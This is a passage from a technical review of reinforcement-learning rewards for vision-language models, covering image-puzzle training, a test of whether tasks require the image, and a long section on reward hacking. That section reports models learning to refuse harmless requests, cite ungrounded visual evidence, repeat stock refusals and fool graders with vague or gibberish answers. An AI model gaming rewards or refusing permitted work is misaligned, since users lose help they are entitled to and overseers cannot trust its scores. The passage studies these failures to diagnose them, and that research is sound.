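| SSL4RL | Rotation, jigsaw, patch position, matching views | Images from the test benchmarks | 73.0 to 80.4 (3B, MMBench) | Yes, but not at a matched budget |
| PuzzleCraft | Jigsaw, rotation, hidden patch | 82,783 from COCO | 64.9 to 67.8 (7B, nine tests) | Only with other groups' released models |
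| SSL-R1 | Rotation, jigsaw, hidden patch, matching views, matching points | 118,000 from COCO | 58.9 to 62.8 (7B, thirteen tests) | Only with other groups' released models |
| AGILE (Zeng and colleagues) | Jigsaw solved in steps | 15,600 of mixed types | 62.1 to 65.2 (7B, nine tests) | Yes, with equal numbers of samples |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the simplest puzzle for most of their experiments in *Jigsaw-R1*. They cut a photograph in two and asked models how the pieces had been arranged. Untrained models did little better than guessing, and GPT-4.1 got only 54 percent right. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 98.8 percent right when it answered directly. The skill barely extended to larger jigsaws. The model got 66.0 percent right with three pieces in a row, where guessing gives 50, and 16.8 percent on a two-by-two grid, where guessing gives 12.5. Its average on four tests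 of spatial relations, counting and visual detail still rose by 3.6 points, while supervised training on the puzzle answers left that average unchanged.

### Gains that depend on written reasoning

Much of the improvement from puzzles appears only when the prompt tells the model to reason before it answers. With such a prompt, Jigsaw-R1 training raised the 7B model's average from 65.6 to 72.0 percent. When the model answered directly, training raised its average only from 80.0 to 80.1 percent. The reasoning prompt had lowered the untrained model's average by 14 points, and training recovered less than half of that loss.

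The model may have recovered those points by learning to answer without relying on its reasoning. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check whether the 3B model's reasoning matched its final answer. As training went on, the answers became more accurate but matched the reasoning less often.

*PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) also reports larger gains when the prompt asks for written reasoning. On six vision tests, jigsaw training raised the 7B model's average from 72.9 to 75.7 percent with reasoning, but only from 74.9 to 75.2 without it. On POPE, the object-presence test, the score rose from 81.8 to 86.5 with reasoning and fell from 86.4 to 86.1 without it, so the model could evidently see most of these objects before the training.

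The jigsaws themselves contributed little of PuzzleCraft's gain. Plain GRPO with a partial-credit jigsaw reward raised the six-test average by only 0.5 points. The other 2.3 points came from two additions. One was GRPO-CARE, an existing variant of GRPO that encourages reasoning consistent with the answer. The other was a weight for each group of answers:

$$w = 4\,d(1-d)\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{G-1}}$$

Here d is the group's mean reward, G the number of answers and M the number of different tile arrangements among them. The weight is largest when a puzzle is of moderate difficulty and the policy is still trying different solutions. If eight answers have a mean reward of 0.44, the weight is 0.99 when all eight arrangements differ and 0.37 when only two are distinct. GRPO-CARE alone earned a higher puzzle reward than the combination but did slightly worse on the benchmarks, so the puzzle reward does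 not reliably show when training is helping.

### Puzzles that were too easy or did not transfer

Training on PuzzleCraft's hidden-patch puzzle raised accuracy on the puzzle from 21 to 63 percent but did not improve the average on nine benchmarks, which went from 64.9 to 64.8. Skills did not transfer well between puzzles either. A model trained on jigsaws fell from 53 to 34 percent on rotation. Training on all three puzzles together improved performance on each of them.

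*SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested four image puzzles as sources of reward. In one, the model had to say whether two altered views came from the same photograph. This puzzle was too easy, and training on it lowered the 3B model's MMBench score from 73.0 to 69.3 percent. With more strongly distorted views, the score rose to 77.9 percent. Rotation and patch position (naming the quadrant a patch came from) gave the best scores, 80.4 and 80.1 percent. Finer rotation angles and smaller jigsaw tiles made those puzzles harder but worsened the benchmark results. Combining all four puzzles was no better than using the best one.

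Much of SSL4RL's gain may depend little on which puzzle is used. The 3B model's score on MMBench's relation questions rose from 41.5 to 80.5 percent after rotation training, and to 73.4 percent after training on the matching-views puzzle, which lowered most other scores. All the runs may have corrected something basic, such as how the model answered this type of question. The 7B model, which already scored 84.7 percent on the relation questions, gained at most 1.4 points on MMBench overall. The models had also trained on images from the benchmark, though not on its questions.

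Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *SSL-R1*, found a larger average gain with a larger model, 3.8 points at 7B compared with 3.4 at 3B. Their puzzles were harder. In one, the model has to match six numbered points on a photograph to the same points on a warped copy, where they are numbered differently. The untrained 3B model solved 0.02 percent of these. Training on this puzzle alone gave the largest gain of the five, at 2.1 points, and training on the hidden-patch puzzle gave the smallest, at 1.5. Finer rotation angles made the results worse, as in SSL4RL, but harder versions of the other four puzzles generally gave better results.

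Training on all five SSL-R1 puzzles together gave a gain of 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the puzzles complementing each other, but the combined runs lasted 2,000 steps while the single-puzzle runs lasted 1,000, so longer training may explain some of the gain. Some puzzles also interfered with others. For example, training on matching views lowered accuracy on the easier hidden-patch puzzle from 21 to 11 percent.

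ViCrit's released 7B model, which was trained on caption puzzles, did poorly when Jeddi and colleagues tested it. With written reasoning, it averaged 60.5 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for the untrained model, and nearly half of the loss came from one visual mathematics test. With direct answers, it scored one point below the untrained model on the six vision tests. It did better on video, averaging 49.8 percent over seven tests, compared with 47.1 for the untrained model. The direct answers are probably the fairer comparison, because the reasoning prompt was PuzzleCraft's own and may not have suited ViCrit.

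### Puzzles or ordinary questions?

A gain over an untrained model does not show that puzzles are a better use of training time than ordinary questions with known answers. Of the five puzzle studies, only AGILE compares the two with roughly equal amounts of training. Its model solves a jigsaw over several turns, writing code to swap tiles or zoom in and then looking at the result. With 20,000 samples in each run, jigsaws gave better results on several benchmarks than ordinary questions did, and an even mix of the two also beat ordinary questions alone.

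Training on the same number of samples can take different amounts of computation, because one jigsaw takes several turns and produces several new images. AGILE also benefits from a stronger model. Before reinforcement learning, it trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate 1,600 jigsaw solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and this step alone accounted for 1.0 of the 3.1 points the model gained across nine benchmarks.

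SSL4RL reports higher scores from training on questions with known answers than from training on puzzles. Guo and colleagues trained the same 3B model on 60 percent of each benchmark's questions, rewarding correct answers, and tested it on the rest. It scored 84.9 percent on MMBench and 73.2 percent on SEED-Bench. The puzzle-trained models came within four points, at 81.4 and 69.8 percent, without using any labels. The model trained on known answers had an advantage, though, because its training questions were of the same kind as the test questions.

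The other comparisons use models that different groups trained on different data. SSL-R1's 7B model averaged 62.8 percent on its thirteen vision tests, ahead of 60.2 for VL-Cogito, which was trained on labelled questions, mainly for reasoning. PuzzleCraft's jigsaw model averaged 75.7 percent on the six vision tests, the same as the released GRPO-CARE model, which was trained on labelled data. Since PuzzleCraft uses the GRPO-CARE method, this tie is no evidence that jigsaws are better than labelled questions for vision, although jigsaws are much cheaper to make.

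### Scenes with nothing to guess from

A policy that ignores the picture can still solve a quarter of four-way rotation puzzles and half of two-piece jigsaws by guessing. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye and colleagues found large gains from blind training on Geometry3K, and they also built a task whose answers are almost impossible to guess without the image.

One program draws a plot with labelled points and generates a question about the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. In one scene this point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. A second image changes only the position of K8, moving it to (6, −1), so the answer becomes 6. Because the question doesn't name K8, the model has to find the lowest point before it can read the value. In other pairs, the change makes a different point the lowest, or alters something irrelevant and leaves the answer the same.

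Each image also has a separate question that asks for the label of the lowest point. The 720 scenes, with two images per scene and two questions per image, give 2,880 training prompts. The pairing affects only the data. Each response is scored separately, with half of the reward for the correct answer and half for the format, and no bonus for getting both images right.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on scenes with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new scenes with 20. Accuracy at finding the unnamed point and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5 percent to 74.0 percent after 30 training steps and 87.5 percent after 100. Accuracy was zero when grey canvases replaced the test images. The next table compares kinds of training after 30 steps. Its results are averaged over three or four runs, and all tests used real images alone.

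| Training | Accuracy on 20-point scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| Scenes | 74.6% |
| Grey canvases | 39.3% |
| Scenes with captions | 54.5% |

Blind training produced none of the gain, but that result is less informative than it looks because the blind policy almost never earned a reward for a correct answer. Its training accuracy started below 1 percent and reached only 2 to 5 percent by step 30, so it could hardly have learned anything except the format.

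The run with captions does not have this problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described each training image without knowing the question, and its description went into the prompt alongside the image. From the caption alone, the untrained model could answer 58 percent of questions about scenes with 8 points and 45 percent about scenes with 12, so the policy could earn much of its reward by reading the caption. By step 30, the policies trained with and without captions were both answering at least 97 percent of their training questions correctly. But the policy trained with captions gained only 12.0 points on the test, compared with 32.3 for the matching runs without captions. Giving it captions during the test as well did not close the gap.

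Leaving the target unnamed was not essential. In three more runs, the coordinate question named the point, and the separate question still asked which point was lowest. Accuracy on the unnamed-target test was 4.2 percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance. The model had apparently learned to find the lowest point from one question and to read a named point's coordinates from the other, and could combine the two skills.

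The reward was also a poor guide to when to stop training. It passed 97 percent of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on new scenes with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the improvement came from how the language model used the visual tokens.

### Necessary and learnable

Ye and colleagues turn these results into a rule for designing tasks, which they call visual resolvability. A correct answer should require the image, and the task should be within the model's reach. They measure both before training by having the model attempt each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. If b is the success rate with the image and q the rate without, the conditions for a useful question are

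$$b - q > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 < b < 1$$

About 93 percent of the 2,880 prompts met both. Without the image, only 133 of 46,080 attempts were correct, or 0.3 percent.

The second condition matters because GRPO needs groups with both right and wrong answers. With five responses and a success rate of p, the chance of such a group is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, or about 94 percent at p = 0.5 and 23 percent at p = 0.05. Without images, the success rate on scenes is 0.3 percent and the chance of a mixed group is about 1.5 percent, which is why the blind runs on scenes learned so little. For the 3B model's blind training on Geometry3K, the chance is roughly 38 percent.

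The rule helps explain some of the puzzle results. A three-by-three jigsaw depends heavily on the image but is almost impossible to learn from under exact matching, which partial credit fixes. A two-piece jigsaw is easy to learn from, but a guess is right half the time. With groups of eight, a policy that guesses would get a mix of right and wrong answers in 99 percent of groups, so mixed groups are not evidence that the policy is using the image.

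A puzzle can meet both conditions and still not teach a useful skill. PuzzleCraft's hidden-patch puzzle required the image, and the model learned it well, but the model's benchmark average did not improve. Developers still have to choose a puzzle that exercises a skill the final task needs.

### Transfer to photographs and open questions

Training on the coordinate scenes improved related skills on other coordinate plots. On a named-point test that Ye and colleagues had built before the training scenes, the share of image pairs answered correctly rose from 76.8 to 94.8 percent. After 30 steps, the gain was 16.2 points with real images and 0.2 points with grey canvases. The effect was much weaker in other formats. Accuracy at reading a marked value from a different style of plot rose by at most 5.3 points, and accuracy at reading tables was already almost perfect.

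To test how the scenes affect performance on ordinary questions, Ye and colleagues mixed them with ViRL39K, a collection of image questions with known answers. They did one run per mixture, each with 7,200 prompts.

| Share of generated scenes | Change on 20-point scenes (points) | Accuracy on new ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% |
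| Two thirds | +27.0 | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% |

Training on ordinary questions improved performance on ordinary questions more than training on generated scenes did. Replacing a third of the ordinary questions with scenes gave most of the gain at finding points in an image, but lost about three of the four points that ordinary training had added to the score on ordinary questions. On two public benchmarks, MathVista and BLINK, the one-third mixture scored about a point above the untrained model, a difference that could be due to chance.

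Training only on generated scenes lowered accuracy on MathVista from 68.2 to 53.2 percent and on BLINK from 53.6 to 45.7 percent. The loss on ViRL39K came mostly from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was about half that of models trained on the other mixtures. Every training answer had been a coordinate or a point's label, so the loss may be due more to the model getting worse at choosing among options than to any decline in visual ability.

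Puzzles made from photographs have a better record of improving performance on photographs. SSL-R1's 3B model improved from 51.9 to 61.7 percent on a test of judging depth in a single image, and its scores on other fine-detail tests rose by several points. SSL-R1 also raised the vision average of ThinkLite-VL-7B, a reasoning model that had already trained on labelled questions, from 59.7 to 62.4 percent without lowering its mathematics scores. The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and PuzzleCraft's results are a reason to check how much of them remains when the model answers directly.

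Nearly all of these tests have short answers, so they provide less evidence on open questions. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o compare their models' captions with those of other VLMs. All four puzzles raised the average score, from 48.3 to between 51.0 and 56.5. The matching-views puzzle raised it most, although it had done worst on MMBench. However, the three component scores given for the untrained model average 33.1, not 48.3, so the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-4o also tends to prefer more detailed answers, whether or not the details are correct, and Guo and colleagues found that their trained models' captions were more detailed. In their examples, the trained model's captions include correct details that the original's missed, such as the score on a scoreboard, but a count of false statements would be better evidence that the captions had become more accurate.

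## How models exploit imperfect rewards

Reward hacking emerged by accident in LLaVA-RLHF, as overlong answers, and in VLM-R1, as unnecessary bounding boxes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose flawed rewards and compared what models learned from them. They describe three kinds of exploitation: refusing harmless requests, citing visual evidence that has no basis in the image, and repeating a template that scores well whatever the question.

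### A reward that favours refusing

In the main task, a model gets an image and a request and must either answer or refuse. Yao and colleagues took the requests from existing safety benchmarks and had a large Qwen model label each one as benign, risky or ambiguous. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first by imitation and then with GRPO on 649 requests (415 benign and 234 risky). They also ran a smaller set of experiments on chart questions.

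The safety task had three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" to decide whether the model refused. On a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a benign one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gives less weight to this decision and adds points for using the same words as a reference answer.
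- The evidence-aware reward also checks whether the response mentions things that are in the image.

The outcome-only reward favours the right decision on every benign or risky request, but the policy has to decide without seeing the label. If a request has probability p of being risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average, and answering earns the same amount with the opposite sign. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever p is above one third. Since 36 percent of the training requests are risky, a policy that refused every request would average +0.12, and one that answered every request would average −0.12. The rewards also subtract 0.01 for each word, so a 100-word answer loses 1 point and a 10-word refusal loses 0.1. With these lengths, the break-even probability falls to about 23 percent.

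Leaving aside small adjustments such as this length penalty, the answer-aware reward is

$$r = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c}$$

where b is the score for the decision and c is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. An answer that contains a quarter of those words gains 1.5 points. The reference for a benign request is an ordinary helpful answer, so a stock refusal gains little from this term. A false answer with the right vocabulary still scores well.

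### Counting the failures that training rewards

An AI assessor, Qwen3-VL-235B, read each response along with the image, request, label and reference answer. It marked a response as hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly, ignored the request or was too cautious to be useful. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses it marked. A high rate doesn't show that the reward caused the failures, because the model may have refused needlessly before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues therefore also calculate a newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR), which covers only the requests where the new response earns more reward than the supervised model's response did:

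$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

Suppose the assessor marks 100 of 320 responses as hacking, an RHR of 31 percent, and 160 responses earn more reward than before. If higher rewards went to better responses, fewer than 50 of the 100 failures would be among those 160. If 70 are, the NRFR is 70 of 160, or 44 percent, so failures are overrepresented among the responses that gained reward. Yao and colleagues found an NRFR above the RHR for the 2B and 32B models, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that training creates new failures rather than only leaving old ones in place.

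The measure doesn't prove this, because it doesn't require the earlier response to have been sound. If a needless refusal shrinks from 40 words to 10, the smaller length penalty raises its reward by 0.3 points, and the measure counts it as a newly rewarded failure even though the earlier response was also a failure.

Directly comparing the two responses gives better evidence. The assessor scored both from 0 to 10. After outcome-only training, the 2B model's responses scored an average of 0.98 points lower than the supervised model's. At 32B, 54.9 percent of responses got worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) independently found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit flawed task specifications more often, by 32 to 170 percent in four pairs of open models.

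### Model size

The table shows the hacking rate on 320 benign and risky requests.

| Training reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer-aware with a keyword check of evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, and the answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size. It also raised the average quality score at every size, though by only 0.01 points for the 8B model. Despite the higher average, even the 32B model with the answer-aware reward responded worse than its supervised version to 26.4 percent of requests.

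Studies of text-only models give conflicting evidence on whether larger models exploit rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though none had eliminated the gap. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that the hacking rate in the environment it used rose with model size, from 8 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion.

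The difficulty of the exploit may explain the difference. Any model can refuse every request, but a larger model gains less from doing so because it is better at telling which requests are harmless. The larger model has the advantage when the exploit requires figuring out how the scoring works.

### Ambiguous requests

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with ambiguous requests added to the training and test data. Under the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate rose from 42.6 to 48.1 percent for the 2B model and from 33.2 to 39.3 percent for the 4B model. Ambiguous requests made up 182 of the 512 test items. If the 2B model's rate on the other items stayed at 42.6 percent, its rate on the ambiguous ones was about 58 percent.

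Some of this increase comes from the reward design. Refusing an ambiguous request earns 2 points and answering it earns 0.5, yet the reference responses to these requests are answers with a brief safety note. A policy that maximises the reward will therefore refuse these requests, and the assessor tends to mark those refusals as hacking.

The answer-aware reward favours answering ambiguous requests, but the 2B model's hacking rate still rose, from 25.5 to 30.6 percent. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the design of the rewards rather than the difficulty of the requests, but their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

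Needless refusal can also start before reinforcement learning. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that supervised safety training can tie refusals to particular words in the question. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), attaching a blank image clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 model settings, making 10 stricter and 7 more permissive.

### Checking evidence by keyword or by judge

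For the evidence-aware reward, a Qwen model listed the things visible in each training image, about 19 on average. The reward adds 0.5e − 0.8h to the answer-aware one, where

$$e = 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed things mentioned}}{\text{things on the list}}}, \qquad h = 2\cdot\frac{\text{content words in neither the list nor the reference}}{\text{all content words}}$$

Suppose a refusal of a benign request has four content words, none of them on the list or in the reference. Then h is 2, which lowers the reward by 1.6 points. If the policy adds the names of four listed objects, half of the content words have support, so the penalty falls to 0.8, and e adds 0.34. The reward rises by about 1.1 points, although the refusal is no more useful.

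This check raised the hacking rate at all four model sizes compared with the answer-aware reward. The increase at 2B, from 25.5 to 27.7 percent, is only about seven responses and could be chance, but the rises at the other sizes make a real effect more likely. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to policies mentioning objects merely to collect the reward. The penalty could also contribute, because it counts a true detail as a hallucination if it is missing from both texts, which discourages full answers.

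On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced both keyword terms with a VLM judge that takes the image as input and checks whether the response's claims match it. A grounded response gets 2 points, a partly grounded one 0.5 and an ungrounded one −2, all at half weight. Adding this judge to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They conclude that evidence rewards help only when the check is reliable, and recommend either a judge or a hard gate like PEARL's.

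The contrast is suggestive, but the task changed along with the check. Chart questions have definite answers, and hacking was already less common on them. Refusals also skip the judge and score 0, which is better than the −2 for an ungrounded answer. This matters little for charts, where the questions give no reason to refuse, but the same scoring might have encouraged refusals on the safety task. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also assessed the final results, so the policy may have learned to produce answers this model accepts without getting better at reading charts.

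Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on text-only medical and science questions, keeping the questions and rubrics the same and changing only the model that checked whether answers met the criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model being trained had newly gained credit and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously judged unmet. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b.

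The panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, so this result has firmer support than the chart comparison. It is also evidence against relying on larger policies, because the rise with the weak checker was about the same at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Even with a better checker, gpt-oss-120b, judges that worked without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points but was less accurate and less concise.

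Policies can also find phrases that fool model-based graders. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes pilot runs in which, after more than 500 training iterations, a VLM answered counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some language-model graders accepted. Huang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned grader on text-only problems and found that it became unreliable after about 450 iterations, mostly because it accepted single symbols or gibberish as correct answers.

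### Visual evidence that plays no part in the answer

Some models zoom in on part of the image and add the crop to their reasoning. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by swapping each crop for one from the wrong place. Accuracy barely changed, but it changed much more when mistakes were put into the written reasoning instead.

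They trace this to a reward for including crops, regardless of what the crops show. A policy can earn this reward with an irrelevant crop and work out the answer from the text and the original image. The result supports Yao and colleagues' account of superficial evidence, and it doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion because the test compares answers with known ones.

### How far to trust the assessor

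Yao and colleagues did not check their assessor's verdicts against human ones. Other studies have compared similar judges with people, with mixed results. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had two people mark which reasoning steps in 300 samples matched the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.66, and those of the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, at 0.69.

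Invented content is particularly hard for judges to catch. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had people review 120 descriptions of scientific charts. The reviewers found wrong numbers in 55 descriptions and invented content in 30. GPT-4o, which was given an expert description of each chart for comparison, caught 47 of the 55 with wrong numbers but only 2 of the 30 with invented content. Yao and colleagues used a different model as their assessor, but it answered only 58.4 percent of the questions about these charts correctly.

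The assessor also belongs to the same model family as the policies. In *VIABLE* (2026), which tests judges on assistance for visually impaired people, Qwen3-VL-8B chose its own response over the reference in 87.8 percent of pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 94.2 percent. A preference for the family's style would affect all the Qwen3-VL policies, so it should distort comparisons between them less than it distorts the rates themselves.

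The results on refusals are probably the most reliable, because an assessor with the label and a reference answer can recognise a needless refusal from the text alone. The results on evidence depend on how accurately the assessor reads the image. If it misses invented evidence as often as GPT-4o did, the true hacking rates are higher than those reported, and a difference of 1.5 or 2.2 points could disappear or grow.

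### Fixed templates and the choice of algorithm

Yao and colleagues compared training algorithms using an unrealistic reward. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earns 5 points, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earn 1, and everything else earns −1, with a further penalty for long responses. The reward does not depend on the label, so the best policy gives this exact refusal to every request.

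They compared GRPO with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, and with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate at 2B | Hacking rate at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% (range over all sizes) | 48–53% (range over all sizes) |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |
| RLOO | 67–68% (range over all sizes) | 67–68% (range over all sizes) |

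The way GRPO and RLOO calculate advantages helps explain the gap between them. If one of eight answers is the rewarded sentence and the others earn −1, RLOO gives that sentence an advantage of +6, while GRPO gives it +2.65 no matter how large its reward is.

Yao and colleagues call GRPO the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable. But a policy can raise its score under this reward only by hacking, so an algorithm that learns more slowly looks safer. At 2B, GRPO was the slowest of the three algorithms to reach a high reward, and longer training might have brought it to the same template. With a good reward, this slowness would be a disadvantage.

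Two text-only studies found GRPO less reliable than DAPO. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), GRPO with a small drift penalty produced short answers that still earned rewards, some without any reasoning. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO averages the loss within each answer, which favours short answers. *ProRetrieval* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write search programs. On shopping data, GRPO and DAPO reached almost the same peak performance, but GRPO declined after step 550 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO remained stable. On email data, both were stable throughout.

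Less extreme rewards can produce filler too. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, rewarded chart models for reasoning of sufficient length, and in some runs the models padded it with blank lines or repeated steps. The researchers fixed this by giving half the reward once the reasoning reached 100 tokens and the rest at the full target length, and nothing to responses with more than five line breaks in a row.

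### Which exploits appear, and when

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with text-only models by measuring, before training, how often the policy produced each kind of flawed answer and how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw that ranked highest on the two measures combined. The flaw the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only 6 of those runs. Refusals fit this pattern because they made up about 12 percent of the examples Yao and colleagues used for supervised training.

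Exploitation can also start suddenly. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and measured how often its answer stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. In two separate runs, this share stayed between 75 and 78 percent until about step 16, then rose to about 91 percent within a dozen steps. The measure doesn't require an AI judge, but it also rises when a model becomes more accurate on questions that don't depend on the order of events.

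Xu then subtracted a penalty λ whenever an answer was correct and shuffling did not change it. With λ at 1, starting the penalty before the rise lowered the share of unchanged answers to 60 percent, while starting it afterwards left the share between 78 and 88 percent. In runs that used the penalty from the beginning, the share settled at 67 percent with λ at 1 and 48 percent with λ at 2. Accuracy in those runs was 61 and 55 percent, respectively, compared with 82 percent without the penalty.

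Xu thinks the lost accuracy came mainly from questions that the model had been answering correctly without watching the video. The reward formula may be another cause. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 − λ if shuffling the frames doesn't change it, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. When λ is 1, the correct answer earns 0, so the policy gets more reward for answering wrongly if a single frame is enough to answer the question.

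## How full training runs combine rewards

Xu's penalty added one term to the reward for one kind of question. Training a general-purpose VLM requires combining many rewards in the same run, because a program can check a bounding box or a sum but not a long description. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, from January 2026, describes in some detail how to do this.

### STEP3-VL-10B: checked and judged answers

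StepFun sorts prompts by whether their answers can be checked. It has gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model, verify each candidate prompt four times, and treats the prompt as checkable only if all four results agree. Chat requests with no definite answer go into a separate set.

Prompts with checkable answers get one of two kinds of reward. When the model has to locate something, a program measures the overlap between boxes or the distance between points, and the reward shrinks as the error grows. For other visual questions, gpt-oss-120b compares the response with the known answer. It accepts equivalent expressions and unusual notation, and it marks down correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. StepFun says training was more stable with this judge than with string matching, but gives no figures.

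Because gpt-oss-120b can't process images, it would probably still miss errors like the two cancelling misreadings in the bookshop example. Before training, StepFun does use an early version of STEP3-VL to filter out prompts whose image and question are barely related, but this can't show whether a particular response is based on a correct reading of the image.

For open-ended prompts, a judge compares each response with one from a stronger model, reasons about the two and then gives a score. Each response needs only one comparison.

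Three penalties, also applied by models, limit what a response can gain by pleasing the judge:

- A response loses reward if it mixes languages or answers in a different language from the question.
- Its reward drops to zero if it contains an invented reference or link.
- It loses reward for unjustified certainty, which should encourage the policy to admit when the image or question leaves something open.

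The last two penalties work against the preference for invented details that Zou and colleagues found in judges. Setting the reward to zero is stricter than subtracting a fixed amount, which a fluent answer could offset by scoring well elsewhere. StepFun doesn't give the size of the other two penalties or measure the error rate of any of the three.

The model trains on checkable prompts for 600 iterations, then on open-ended prompts for 300. It then trains for another 500 iterations on checkable prompts to learn to combine several of its own earlier answers. Based on the batch sizes, the three stages use about 4.9 million, 1.2 million and 0.5 million responses, so roughly four fifths of the responses are scored against known answers.

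StepFun uses PPO, one of the older methods that train a second network to predict the reward. With StepFun's settings and a single reward R at the end of the response, the advantage of each token is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where V(s_t) is the predicted reward given the prompt and the response so far. If all 16 responses to a prompt are correct and the network predicts 0.9, each token still has an advantage of +0.1. Under GRPO it would be zero.

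During the first 600 iterations, the reward approached 0.8 without levelling off. The average response grew longer and then returned to its original length, because responses to reasoning tasks got longer while those to perception tasks got shorter. StepFun's published ablations cover the vision encoder, the optimizer and one architectural technique, so they don't measure how much any part of the reward system contributed.

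### Other ways to divide the work

Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* and Z.ai's *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describe similar combinations, as does *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP3-VL-10B | Programs for locations, a text-only judge for most other answers | Judge compares with a stronger model's response | Checkable first, then open-ended |
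| Qwen3-VL | Rules and code execution | Judges with a reference answer | Reasoning first, then general tasks |
| GLM-4.5V | Separate checks for each subject, some with a language model | Reward model | Together |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rules, with partial credit on visual tasks | Judges with several rubrics | Visual tasks first, then text and images together |

The Qwen team's general stage includes prompts chosen because they provoke rare faults, such as endless repetition or mixed languages. A penalty does little to correct a fault that hardly ever occurs during training. If a fault appears in one response in a thousand, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 responses will contain an example. If the chosen prompts raise the rate to one in five, about 97 percent will.

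Qwen3-VL's training has no separate reward for format because the prompts already specify the format. Z.ai recommends teaching the format by imitation before reinforcement learning, since frequent format errors can destabilise a run that rewards both format and correctness. Z.ai also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because VLMs drifted faster than text-only models and restricting that drift noticeably limited what they learned.

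Moonshot uses judges to score qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, in addition to rewarding verified results. The judges use different rubrics for different kinds of task to make reward hacking harder. Moonshot's update, like RLOO's, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so halving the reward for a correct answer halves its advantage. The scale of each reward therefore matters more than it does under GRPO.

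Moonshot also tested whether reinforcement learning on visual tasks harms performance on text. Scores rose from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and from 84.3 to 86.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It is unclear whether the images contributed to these gains, because there was no comparison run that used the same amount of computation on text tasks. The blind-training experiments suggest that practice at reasoning could account for some of the improvement.

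### When one checker is faulty

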